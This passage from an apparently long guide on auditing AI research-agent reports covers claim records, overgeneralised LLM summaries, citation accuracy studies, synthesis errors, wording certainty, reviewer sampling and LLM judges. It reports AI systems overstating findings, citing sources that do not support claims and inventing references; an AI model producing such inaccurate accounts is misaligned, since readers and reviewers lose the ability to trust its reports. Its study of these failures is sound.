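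Audit effort measures time but not accuracy, and a reviewer who approves everything will be quick. Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating the effort automatically from the number of steps and sources in a claim's path. This estimate is easy to produce, but a false claim with one source and no reasoning steps would look very simple to audit. A better approach would measure both time and the share of known errors that reviewers catch.

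None of the four measures would change if the search had missed half the relevant studies, so the graph does not replace the search log.

### Is the graph worth its cost?

Rasheed and colleagues respond to the objection that graphs are too expensive to maintain over long research tasks. They argue that checking a report by hand can cost more than producing it, while automated checks on a graph take milliseconds per claim. They also cite *Knowledge Graph of Thoughts* (Besta and colleagues, 2025), in which agents that stored their work as a graph cost less and completed more tasks than agents without one. This evidence is indirect because the agents used the graph to solve problems, not to audit a report. The millisecond figure also covers only the automated check, and a person still has to read the passage behind any claim that matters.

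Rasheed and colleagues want the system to check each claim during writing, and to block unverified claims or send them to a person. They argue that a check after publication comes too late, because errors have already spread through the report and the agent's reasoning is lost. A related objection is that checking during writing will slow the agent down, but they think a short delay saves people from spending much more time finding the errors later.

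The case that ordinary logs are sufficient is stronger than Rasheed and colleagues allow. The tracing by Hirsch and colleagues shows that a full log can contain enough information, although they needed an imperfect LLM judge to reconstruct the links. A graph would let a reviewer look up directly which sources support a claim or how the agent handled a conflict. The reply by Rasheed and colleagues therefore shows that a graph is more convenient, but not that good logs are useless.

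Rasheed and colleagues argue that readers need to know which source supports a claim even when the claim is correct, so they disagree with people who expect better models to make source records unnecessary. This is their most persuasive point, because a manager can't defend a decision just by saying that the model is usually right.

The standard is only a proposal in a perspective paper. Rasheed and colleagues define audit effort as a quantity to measure with human experts, but they report no measurements of it. The two graphs in their example are illustrations, and the one with explicit reasoning scores 100% on coverage, soundness and contradiction transparency. Researchers could test the idea by giving two groups of reviewers the same reports with known errors, one group with the graph and the other with ordinary links, and comparing how long each group takes and how many errors it finds.

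### A complete record for one claim

The manager can keep the same information for a single claim in a table, without a graph database. The table can also hold the saved copy and hash that the graph lacks. Everything in this record is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At one hospital, missed outpatient appointments fell from 13% to 8% after text reminders began |
| Location | Manager's report, summary, third sentence |
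| Source | The hospital's paper on text reminders, 2024 |
| Identifier | DOI 10.0000/reminders.2024, checked against the title and authors in the register |
| Version | Version 2, which the publisher dates 3 March 2025 |
| What the agent read | Full PDF without supplements, opened 12 May 2026 at 09:21 UTC |
| How the agent found it | Search 1 in the search log |
| Public archive copy | None. The look-up at 09:24 UTC ran normally and returned no copy |
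| Saved copy | PDF in the hospital library's files |
| File hash | SHA-256, beginning 9f3a41 and ending b7c07e. The full hash is in the library's register |
| Supporting passage | "Patients missed 130 of 1,000 appointments before text reminders began and 80 of 1,000 afterwards." Results, page 4 |
| Calculation | 130/1,000 = 13% and 80/1,000 = 8% |
| Passage that limits the claim | "The clinics also introduced evening appointments in these months." Methods, page 3 |
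| Path to the report | PDF, then researcher agent's note 14, then the orchestrator's sentence. Both agents used Model A, version 4.1 |
| Source labels | Primary, origin A, evaluates its own scheme, low reliability for the effect of reminders |
| Conflicting source | The *Northfield Health Review* calls the study a trial. The Methods section describes a comparison of two periods |
| Support according to the model | Yes, strength 0.95 |
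| Support according to a person | Yes, for the fall itself. The passage does not show that reminders caused it. Librarian, 14 May 2026 |

A colleague can check the claim without running the search again. They calculate the hash of the saved PDF, compare it with the library's register, and read the two passages on pages 3 and 4. The entry for the archive also shows that no public copy was available, so they should not expect to find one if the publisher's page disappears.

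The last entry prevents a common misuse of the record. If a later draft changes the sentence to "reminders cut missed appointments", the old approval no longer applies, because the librarian approved only the claim that missed appointments fell, not that reminders caused the fall. The agent should open a new record, and a person should judge whether the passage supports the new wording.

Few readers would want this much detail for every sentence. The identifier, access date and supporting passage may be enough for a minor claim, but a decisive claim should have the full record, especially if its source is a web page that the publisher can edit.

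## Why does weak evidence read as confident, and how should conclusions be worded?

Most readers of the manager's report will never open the record behind a claim, so they will judge the evidence by the wording of the conclusion. That wording can easily become firmer than the evidence supports as agents condense and combine their sources.

### How uncertainty disappears

Qualifications are easy to cut because a sentence reads well without them. A summary that gives the invented hospital paper's 38% without its confidence interval is shorter and sounds more exact. The agent may also never have collected the qualifications. In *SciLitBench*, models missed most of the limitations that researchers had recorded.

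A finding about one group reads as a general claim when the writer leaves out the group. For example, "patients at this hospital missed fewer appointments when sent reminders" becomes "reminders reduce missed appointments", which seems to apply to every hospital.

Averages can hide disagreement. Suppose that after clinics began sending reminders, missed appointments fell by 30% in three city clinics and rose by 10% in three rural clinics of the same size. "Reminders cut missed appointments by 10% on average" is correct, but it doesn't describe any of the six clinics, and it would lead a rural manager to expect a fall where the rural clinics saw a rise.

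Readers can't tell from the text that evidence is missing unless the writer says so. A report based on 12 of 30 relevant studies can read exactly like one based on all 30.

### Summaries that go further than the study

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured how often models broaden a study's conclusions, using 4,900 summaries from ten models. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the older models from January 2024 and the newer ones in March 2025. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading medical and science journals, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles.

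People then coded whether each text contained a "generalised" conclusion, meaning one that described a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), reported results in the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, one trial's conclusion was that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's output described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

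Overall, the odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high in the models' summaries as in the abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models' summaries of full articles with experts' summaries of the same articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported this as "five times more likely", and Peters and Chin-Yee's paper uses similar words, but this wording treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities. If 20% of the experts' summaries had contained generalised conclusions, about 55% of the models' would have, which is less than three times as many.

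Most models did worse when asked for accuracy in a test on 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a generalised conclusion.

| Model | Generalised summaries, simple request | Generalised summaries, request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, helped much more. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

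Peters and Chin-Yee also recommend Claude, because none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. The evidence for recommending Claude 3.7 Sonnet is weak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalised in 40 of 100 summaries and ChatGPT-4.5 in 41, yet of the two, they list only ChatGPT-4.5 among the models that overgeneralise. The p-values were 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, and neither meets the paper's corrected threshold of 0.025.

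The coding measures wording, so a generalised summary is not necessarily false. A change from "was associated" to "is associated" is counted the same way as the change to the dulaglutide finding. How much such wording misleads depends on how people read it. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Generics in science communication* that audiences can interpret the same unquantified statement differently.

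There seems to be no direct replication with the models of 2026, but there is some indirect evidence. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use. AI-assisted writing may be removing caution, but this is a before-and-after comparison, like the hospital's, and other changes in the field could explain the drop. Counts of cautious words are also a poor guide to the evidence on their own. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that such words are nearly universal in most fields but less so in two journals, perhaps because mathematical results need fewer of them.

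### Tone and support in AI search

A cautious tone does not guarantee good evidence either. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) audited AI search engines and deep research agents using eight measures based on problems that users had identified. They asked 303 questions, 168 on debated issues and 135 from experts in various fields. The results date from 27 August 2025. The paper refers to nine systems, but its tables cover 11 configurations, five for ordinary search and six for deep research.

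| Measure | What it counts | Ordinary search | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers | Debate answers that don't include points both for and against | 48.7–90.4% | 0–94.8% |
| Overconfident answers | Debate answers that are one-sided and get the top confidence score | 16.4–81.6% | 0–19.6% |
| Relevant statements | Statements that help to answer the question | 41.1–85.4% | 12.4–87.5% |
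| Uncited sources | Listed sources that the answer never cites | 0–51.7% | 0–66.3% |
| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | 23.1–58.9% | 12.5–97.5% |
| Source necessity | Listed sources needed to cover all the supported statements | 32.8–69.0% | 5.5–87.5% |
| Citation accuracy | Citations whose source supports the statement | 31.4–68.3% | 39.3–79.1% |
| Citation thoroughness | Correct citations given, as a share of all those possible | 17.9–24.4% | 9.1–96.8% |

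The paper summarises citation accuracy for deep research as 40% to 80%. GPT-5's deep research mode scored highest, at 79.1%, while its ordinary web search scored lowest, at 31.4%.

#### How the confidence score works

An LLM judge read each question and answer and rated how confident the answer sounded on a five-level scale, from "strongly not confident" to "strongly confident". The judge was GPT-5 according to the main text and GPT-4 according to the appendix. Its scores correlated at 0.72 with those of human annotators on 100 answers.

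The score depends only on the answer's language, not on the evidence. The instructions also mix confidence with clarity by defining the top level as "very clear and confident" language. An answer that clearly explains why the evidence is weak could therefore score higher than it should.

The debate questions were leading, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels. A one-sided answer to such a question partly reflects how the question was worded. GPT-5's deep research mode gave a case for banning bottled water when asked why it should be banned, and a case against when asked why it should not. The manager would do better to ask whether reminders work than why they work.

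#### Ordinary search and deep research from the same provider

Venkit and colleagues conclude that deep research modes reduce overconfidence. Comparing each provider's two modes gives a more mixed picture.

| Provider | Overconfident: search, then deep research | One-sided: search, then deep research | Unsupported: search, then deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 81.6%, 5.6% | 83.4%, 63.1% | 31.6%, 97.5% |
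| Microsoft (Bing, Copilot Think Deeper) | 29.5%, 0% | 48.7%, 94.8% | 23.1%, 90.2% |
| You.com | 19.4%, 19.6% | 51.6%, 63.1% | 30.8%, 74.6% |
| OpenAI (GPT-5) | 16.4%, 15.2% | 69.7%, 54.7% | 58.9%, 12.5% |

Overconfidence fell sharply for Perplexity and Microsoft but hardly changed for the other two. Perplexity and Microsoft used more cautious language, but their share of unsupported statements rose to over 90%. On these figures, a reader who trusted the more cautious report would have trusted the one with less support.

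The figures for unsupported statements need confirmation, however. In three configurations, including both GPT-5 modes, the shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%, although nothing in the definitions links them. The value 87.5% also appears under three different measures for GPT-5's deep research mode. These matches could be coincidence, but they are probably errors in calculating or copying the results. Perplexity's 97.5% share of unsupported statements is hard to reconcile with its citation accuracy of 58.0%, since a correct citation means at least one source supports the statement. The judge's decisions on support also matched people's judgments less well than its confidence scores did, with a correlation of 0.62. The overconfidence figures don't depend on those decisions, so the fall in confident language is better established than the rise in unsupported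 statements.

### Is synthesis the weakest part?

Synthesis means drawing a conclusion from several findings, and an agent can get it wrong even when each finding is right. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) tested this most directly with Kosmos, a research system from Edison Scientific. Kosmos analyses a data set and searches the literature for up to 12 hours, reading about 1,500 papers per run. Every statement in its reports cites either a paper or the code for an analysis.

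Kosmos's developers took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to check them without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The scientists repeated analyses or searched the literature themselves, and judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. The paper gives only percentages for each type of statement, but the counts below match those percentages and were used to calculate the confidence intervals.

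| Type of statement | Accurate | Counts that fit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | 64% to 92% |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | 36% to 77% |

With only 19 synthesis statements, the gap between synthesis and literature could be due to chance. The gap between synthesis and the other two types combined is probably not due to chance, although statements from the same report may share errors. The developers also chose the three reports, which they call representative. An interpretation often has no single right answer, so some of the eight rejections may reflect a difference of opinion.

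Mitchener and colleagues say that Kosmos tends to make excessively strong claims and to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. They have little reason to exaggerate these weaknesses in their own product.

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, independently checked three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation biology by comparing each with what randomly chosen genes would show. They judged one hypothesis false. Kosmos had presented it as an interesting discovery that certain DNA repair genes predict how strongly cells respond to radiation, but 75.6% of random gene sets did at least as well across the four cell lines. A set of 12 genes for predicting the return of prostate cancer gave an uncertain result. The successful hypothesis involved the gene CDO1, which did better than 99.6% of random genes, although a second gene in the same hypothesis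 did no better than chance. Nusrat and Nusrat warn that Kosmos's fluent explanations can mask uncertainty.

Evidence from medicine supports this. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* reports that models were accurate at extracting data and detecting errors but unreliable at combining sources into a guideline. When asked to predict an update before it was published, they were right 36.7% to 40% of the time. But a wrong prediction can also come from a poor search or an unexpected decision by the people writing the guideline.

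Synthesis is therefore probably the weakest part of these systems, but the evidence is a few small studies that define the task differently. None tested a typical cited report from a deep research agent.

### How small doubts add up

Suppose the manager's report concludes that reminders will reduce missed appointments at the manager's own hospital. In this invented example, the conclusion depends on five claims: the researchers counted missed appointments correctly, the reminders caused the fall, the manager's patients resemble those in the studies, the hospital has their current phone numbers, and the effect lasts. The conclusion fails if any of the five is wrong. If each is 90% likely to be true and they are independent, the probability that all five are true is

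0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59, or 59%

A report could fairly call each claim "very likely", and a reader would assume the same of the conclusion. For the conclusion to be 90% likely, each claim would have to be about 98% likely.

Dependence between the claims changes the result. In general, the probability of each claim has to assume that the earlier ones are true.

| Relation between the five claims | Calculation | Probability that all are true |
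|---|---|---|
| They stand or fall together | 0.9 | 90% |
| Once the first is true, each of the others is 97% likely given those before it | 0.9 × 0.97⁴ | 80% |
| They are independent | 0.9⁵ | 59% |
| At most one of them can be wrong | 1 − 5 × 0.1 | 50% |

Claims from the same good study are often right together, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent can make a conclusion seem less likely than it is. If the manager knows only that each claim is 90% likely, they can say that the conclusion is between 50% and 90% likely.

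The multiplication applies only to claims that the conclusion needs. If any one of five independent findings would be enough to establish the conclusion, it would fail only if all five were wrong, a chance of one in 100,000. A report should make clear whether its conclusion needs every claim or only one of them.

### Rating certainty separately from the size of an effect

"Strong evidence of an effect" and "evidence of a strong effect" are easy to confuse. In GRADE, a system that Cochrane and many guideline writers use, reviewers estimate the size of an effect, then separately rate their certainty in that estimate as high, moderate, low or very low. They do this for each outcome, so the evidence on missed appointments could get a different rating from the evidence on staff time.

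In the usual version, evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating and evidence from observational studies starts with a low one. Reviewers lower the rating for flaws in how the studies were run, conflicting results, patients or settings that differ from those in the question, wide confidence intervals, and signs that some results went unpublished. They can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for instance when the effect is very large. Size and certainty are therefore partly linked, but a large effect alone doesn't make weak evidence strong.

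The manager can use the rating to choose the verb and the size to choose the adverb.

| Certainty | If the effect is large | If the effect is small |
|---|---|---|
| High | Reminders greatly reduce missed appointments | Reminders slightly reduce missed appointments |
| Moderate | Reminders probably greatly reduce them | Reminders probably slightly reduce them |
| Low | Reminders may greatly reduce them | Reminders may slightly reduce them |
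| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain |

The hospital's study found a large fall in missed appointments, but it compared two periods and the clinics added evening appointments in the second, so its certainty is very low. Suppose the six randomised trials in the university's review found that patients missed 10 of every 100 appointments with reminders and 12 of every 100 without. That effect is much smaller than the hospital's but deserves more trust. If the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.2 to 3.8 fewer missed appointments per 100, the reviewers might lower the certainty from high to moderate, because the true effect could be close to zero.

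### One conclusion, rewritten

The agent's draft ends with this sentence. The draft, the revision and the evidence behind them are invented.

"Studies show that text reminders cut missed appointments by 38% and save staff time in all types of clinic."

The manager could replace it with this paragraph:

"Text reminders probably reduce missed outpatient appointments slightly. In a systematic review of six randomised trials in city clinics, patients missed 10 of every 100 appointments with reminders and 12 of every 100 without. One hospital evaluated its own scheme and reported a larger fall, from 13% to 8%, but it introduced evening appointments at the same time as the reminders. A company that sells reminders says they save staff time, but the review found no saving. We searched one database and the open web for studies since 2020 and found no randomised trial in rural clinics, but we have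 not yet read two possible ones or searched a trial register."

The new version limits the finding to outpatients in city clinics. It also shows which figures come from trials and which come from an organisation with an interest in the result, and it reports the conflict over staff time instead of averaging the conflicting figures.

*RIGOURATE* (2026) reports that overstated scientific claims more often contain precise numbers and words such as "will", "fully" and "exactly", so these are worth checking in any draft. The agent's draft has both a bare "38%" and "all types of clinic". "Show" and "demonstrate" were slightly less common in overstated claims, so searching only for those verbs would miss many overstatements.

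### When caveats make a report useless

A reader who has to make a decision may object that the rewritten conclusion is several times longer and much less definite. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this objection. In the study, 12 models revised 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT. OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 on added clearly more qualifications that the paragraph didn't support than the original writers had used, and GPT-6 Astra added the most.

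The added qualifications were mostly unnecessary. Two PhD students checked 60 of them against the full papers and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and three were wrong. GPT-6 Astra also withdrew some of the authors' claims, and these changes were more useful. Of the 18 changes that both students regarded as retractions, they agreed that 13 were warranted and only one was unnecessary.

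Four other students rated GPT-6 Astra's paragraphs for ease of reading on a scale of 1 to 7. The average was 5.75 when the model had only polished the text and 5.05 when it had tried to answer a reviewer's likely concerns. The students also found that the more cautious version took more effort to read. They answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the questions were too easy to show whether the extra caution affected understanding. Four students are too few to tell us much about other readers.

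AI reviewers had the opposite preference. When Liao and colleagues removed only the qualifications, the reviewers gave overall scores that were 0.82 points lower out of 10, though part of the drop may reflect lost content. A company that used an LLM judge to improve its research agent could therefore reward caveats that people don't need.

The models in this test erred in the opposite direction from those that Peters and Chin-Yee tested, but these models were revising an author's paragraph for review, not summarising a study for a reader. A general request for accuracy had bad side effects in both tests. It made most models' summaries broader in 2025 and led newer models to add unsupported qualifications in 2026. The manager would do better to ask for specific items, such as the population, the type of study, any conflicting result and what the search could not reach.

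Liao and colleagues distinguish caveats that describe a real limit in the evidence from caveats that only make a claim harder to criticise. "Further research may be needed" could follow any conclusion, so it gives the manager no information. The two unread trials are worth mentioning because they could change the decision for a rural clinic, while the exact search dates can stay in the log. Even a one-sentence summary can include the most important limit: "Text reminders probably reduce missed appointments slightly in city clinics, but we found no trial in rural ones."

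## How much can human reviewers catch, and what should they check first?

A carefully worded conclusion helps only if it matches the evidence, and checking that requires opening the sources. Most readers don't open them, and those who do can still miss errors. A reviewer with a few hours has to decide which claims to check and how much finding no errors would prove.

### Do readers open the sources?

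In everyday searches, people rarely open the sources behind an AI summary. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* describes the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google showed them an AI summary, they clicked on one of its sources in only 1% of visits. The typical summary was 67 words long, and many of the searches probably didn't need checking, so this figure is a poor guide to how often people check the sources of a long research report.

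People also check few references when their task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems but didn't mention the references to them. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. The students' satisfaction scores were still mostly above 4 out of 5.

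The way a page displays its sources also affects how often readers open them. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), an experiment with 394 people, most participants never clicked on a source. Those who had to expand a list to see the sources clicked 0.85 times on average, compared with 0.32 times for those who could preview the details by hovering over a citation. A preview may satisfy a reader's curiosity without showing whether the source supports the claim.

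*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that sets out the evidence claim by claim. The interface led people to examine answers more critically, but they rated it less usable than an ordinary one. They also clicked more, 12.5 times on average compared with 8.3, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.137).

### Do citations raise trust even when they are irrelevant?

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2024 experiment in which 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one or five. Some of those shown citations saw relevant links, while others saw links that belonged to other people's questions.

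Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points on a scale of 1 to 10, compared with no citations. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, so random citations raised it by about 0.13. The paper concludes that even random citations raise trost, but a rough calculation from the group sizes gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.1 to 0.3 for that gain, so they may have no effect.

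Participants checked citations for only 9.8% of the answers that had them, and checking meant hovering over a citation number to see the web address. People who checked trusted the answers less, perhaps because they were already suspicious. Those who checked a random citation did not noticeably lose trust in later answers.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment in which 4,927 US adults rated answers to nine questions on a 7-point scale. Adding reference links raised trust by 0.09 points (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.13). Replacing one link with a broken or irrelevant one changed trust by only −0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. Participants spent about six seconds longer on each answer when it had references, but didn't seem to notice the bad links.

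This experiment is good evidence that people overlook one bad link among good ones, but it did not test a list of only bad links. The evidence on irrelevant links is weak because only two questions included one. The confidence interval for their effect runs from about −0.14 to 0.12, a range wider than the gain from having references.

In another part of the experiment, Li and Aral highlighted text to show how confident the AI was in it. The highlighting lowered participants' trust by 0.16 points, but they also spent about five seconds less on each answer, so this kind of caveat did not make them read more closely.

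*Search Arena* (2025) analysed which AI search answers users preferred. Irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) were almost as strongly associated with users' preference as supporting ones (0.29). The analysis was not a controlled experiment, so answers with many citations may also have been better in other ways.

Researchers seem less impressed by the number of citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 choices between pairs of scientific answers, made by 102 researchers who had access to the sources. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than the other was 3.5 percentage points less likely to be chosen, while one that drew on a greater variety of sources was 1.8 points more likely. But the analysis did not measure whether the citations supported the text, so it can't show whether these researchers would catch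 one that didn't.

### A reference that survived its author's checks

Maxim Topaz, who led the audit of fabricated references in *The Lancet*, became interested in the problem after one appeared in his own manuscript. In a Chinese-language interview, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), he said he had used an AI chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. As an AI researcher, he knew that these tools invent references, so he made a point of checking them all. After several rounds of revision, the journal's editor questioned a reference that the chatbot had added and Topaz had missed.

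CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* also reports that the invented reference got past several layers of peer review before an editor caught it. Neither account makes clear whether the chatbot added the reference before or after Topaz checked the list. If it was after, even a careful check could not have found it. It is safest to check references after the last AI edit, and comparing the lists from before and after each edit would reveal any additions.

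The two accounts also differ on what happened to the papers in his audit. CBS News reports that none of the errors had been corrected, but Topaz told 林 that 98.4% of the affected papers had no correction or retraction. A reviewer who checked only the CBS article would approve the stronger claim.

### When a person checks an AI's extraction

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of extracting data in six ongoing systematic reviews. In one, a Claude model (2.1, 3 Opus or 3.5 Sonnet) extracted the data and a person verified them. In the other, people did all the work. Adjudicators who did not know which method had produced each entry judged the results, which covered 9,341 data items from 63 studies.

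| Measure | AI extraction checked by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect entries | 9.0% (8.4% to 9.6%) | 11.0% (10.4% to 11.7%) |
| Major errors | 2.5% (2.2% to 2.8%) | 2.7% (2.4% to 3.1%) |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% (88.6% to 90.1%) | 86.5% (85.7% to 87.3%) |

The AI-assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Missed data were the most common error with both methods.

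The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, whose widths match a calculation that treats every entry as independent. Errors probably cluster within a study or review, so the two-point difference in incorrect entries is less certain than the intervals suggest. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that AI assistance saved time without an obvious loss of accuracy. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, an earlier preprint of the study, concluded that a model "can improve accuracy". The published article says only that AI assistance "may offer a viable, more efficient alternative", although the error rates are the same in both versions.

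#### Does the AI's answer sway the reviewer?

The comparison does not show how many of the model's errors the human reviewers caught. If 12% of the model's entries were wrong before the check and the reviewers added no errors of their own, they removed a quarter of the errors to reach 9%. If 30% were wrong, they removed 70% of the errors, and their review was much more useful even though the final error rate was the same.

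The study also doesn't show whether seeing a wrong entry made reviewers more likely to accept it. Automation bias is a reasonable worry, but there is little direct evidence of it among reviewers of research data. Researchers could test for it by planting errors in an AI's table, then giving the table to half the reviewers before they read each paper and to the other half afterwards. The difference in how many errors the two groups caught would show how much seeing the AI's answers first had swayed reviewers.

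### What a random sample can show

Suppose the hospital manager's report contains 200 claims and a librarian checks 40 of them at random. The numbers in this example are invented. If a share p of all claims is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample is about (1 − p)⁴⁰. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 0.072, or about 7%

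If the librarian finds no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that at most about 7% of the claims are wrong. This formula assumes a very large set of claims. For a report with 200 claims, the limit is slightly lower, at 12 wrong claims, or 6%.

The librarian may also miss errors. If they catch only 80% of the errors in the sample, the limit rises from 7.2% to 9% (0.072 / 0.8 = 0.09).

| Claims checked, with no errors found | Highest likely error rate if the reviewer catches every error | If the reviewer catches 80% |
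|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 17% |
| 40 | 7% | 9% |
| 60 | 5% | 6% |
| 100 | 3% | 4% |

A colleague could estimate the librarian's catch rate by planting known errors in a test report. If the librarian caught 16 of 20 of them, the estimate would be 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 58%. At that rate, if the librarian found no errors in a sample of 40, the actual error rate could still plausibly be about 12%.

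Now suppose the librarian finds four errors in the 40 claims. The estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 23%, or between 8 and 46 wrong claims in the whole report. (The more conservative Clopper–Pearson method gives about 3% to 24%.) If the librarian catches only 80% of errors, the estimate rises to 12.5% and the interval to about 5% to 29%.

Correcting those four claims would still leave about 16 errors in the 160 unchecked claims, assuming the same 10% error rate. The manager should therefore send the report back or have someone check the rest.

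These calculations work only if the librarian picks the claims at random, for example by numbering all 200 and letting a spreadsheet choose 40. If they check the first 40, or the ones that look suspicious, they can infer little about the rest. They should also decide beforehand what counts as an error and record major and minor errors separately.

### Why decisive claims need checking one by one

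The manager's conclusion can be wrong even if the error rate is low. It depends on the review's finding that patients missed 10 of every 100 appointments with reminders and 12 of every 100 without. If that were the only wrong claim among the 200, the error rate would be 0.5%.

Suppose five of the 200 claims are decisive. A random sample of 40 would contain none of them about 32% of the time and all five about once in 3,900 samples. The librarian should therefore check all five, then draw the sample from the other 195.

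Reviewers need to report the two results separately because decisive claims are not typical of the report. They may contain more figures, or the agent may have spent more effort on them, so their error rate can't be used to estimate the error rate for the other claims.

A citation's purpose can help reviewers judge whether its claim is decisive. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), a survey of how reviewers check citations, distinguishes seven purposes, including historical background and the use of another paper's data. An error in trial data taken from another paper could reverse the manager's decision, while an error in the history of text messaging would rarely affect it.

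### An order of work

The following order of checks lets a reviewer stop early if the report has a serious fault. It is based on reasoning, not on an experiment that compared different orders.

1. **The question and search plan.** The librarian compares the user's request with the search log. If the agent dropped the limit to outpatients or skipped an essential database, it may need to search again, and time spent checking the current claims could be wasted.
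2. **The decisive claims.** The librarian opens the source for each one and reads the supporting passage and anything nearby that limits it. If a decisive claim fails, the conclusion has to change whatever the sample shows.
3. **A random sample of the other claims.** This shows whether the manager can rely on the rest of the report, including details that somebody may reuse later.
4. **The rejected sources.** By now the librarian knows what a relevant study looks like and can judge the agent's reasons for rejecting others. They should also try to obtain any important source that the agent could not open.
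5. **The conclusion.** The librarian compares its wording with the claims that survived. They leave this until last because they can't judge it until they know which findings are sound.

Checking only a sample of the rejected sources may not be enough. In the invented search log, the agent rejected 113 results without opening them. If the librarian checked 40 at random and found no relevant studies, there could still be up to six among the other 73, at 95% confidence. The agent kept only 12 studies, so six more could change the answer. Reading all 113 titles and abstracts would be a better use of time than checking another 40 minor claims.

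If each claim takes six minutes to check, a reviewer would need four and a half hours to check five decisive claims and a sample of 40 others. Checking all 200 claims would take 20 hours.

### Reading the passage before the agent's interpretation

A reviewer who reads the agent's sentence before the source knows what answer to expect, and may stop reading at a matching number. Suppose the sentence is "A trial found that reminders cut missed appointments by 38%". The reviewer opens the hospital's paper, sees that the 38% is right, and approves the claim.

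If reviewers read the paper first, they have to describe the result in their own words. They might write, "Missed appointments fell from 13% to 8% after reminders began, but the clinics also introduced evening appointments." When they then read the agent's sentence, they can see that the agent called the study a trial and credited the whole fall to reminders.

Reading the source first also helps reviewers catch omissions, the most common error that Gartlehner and colleagues found. A reviewer who sees a blank cell in a table may assume that the paper doesn't report the value, but one who has already found the value in the paper will notice that it is missing.

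But this way of working is slower, and a reviewer needs to know what to look for in a 40-page paper. The record can show the reviewer the question and where to find the passage, while hiding the agent's answer. The reviewer should still read the methods and the surrounding paragraphs, because the agent chose the passage and may have left out a qualification.

There is no good evidence yet on how many more errors reviewers would catch by working in this order. The reviewers who worked from Claude's entries did at least as well overall as the people who worked without AI, so starting with the AI's answer does not necessarily do serious harm. The extra time is easiest to justify for claims that decide the conclusion.

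### What automated checkers can add

A program can check every claim in a report, which few people have time to do. It is most reliable when the question has an exact answer, such as whether a quoted passage appears in the saved document. Judging whether a source supports a claim is harder. The LLM judge that Hirsch and colleagues built agreed with people on 76% of sentences.

AI judges can also respond to how an answer looks. Hou and colleagues gave four language models the same pairs of scientific answers that the researchers had compared, but no access to the sources. All four models were more likely to choose the answer with a greater variety of citations, by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the researchers. One model was 12.8 points less likely to choose the answer with more citations, while two showed no clear preference about the number. A company that changed its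 AI judge could therefore get a different ranking of the same reports.

A checker, like a second screening model, may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. If both misread "relative reduction" in the same way, the checker will approve the error. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* warns that several studies have let language models assess their own outputs, which raises concerns about bias. According to *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a study protocol, it is still unknown whether a model can reliably find and correct its own extraction errors. The study will test this with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

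#### Using a checker to sort claims

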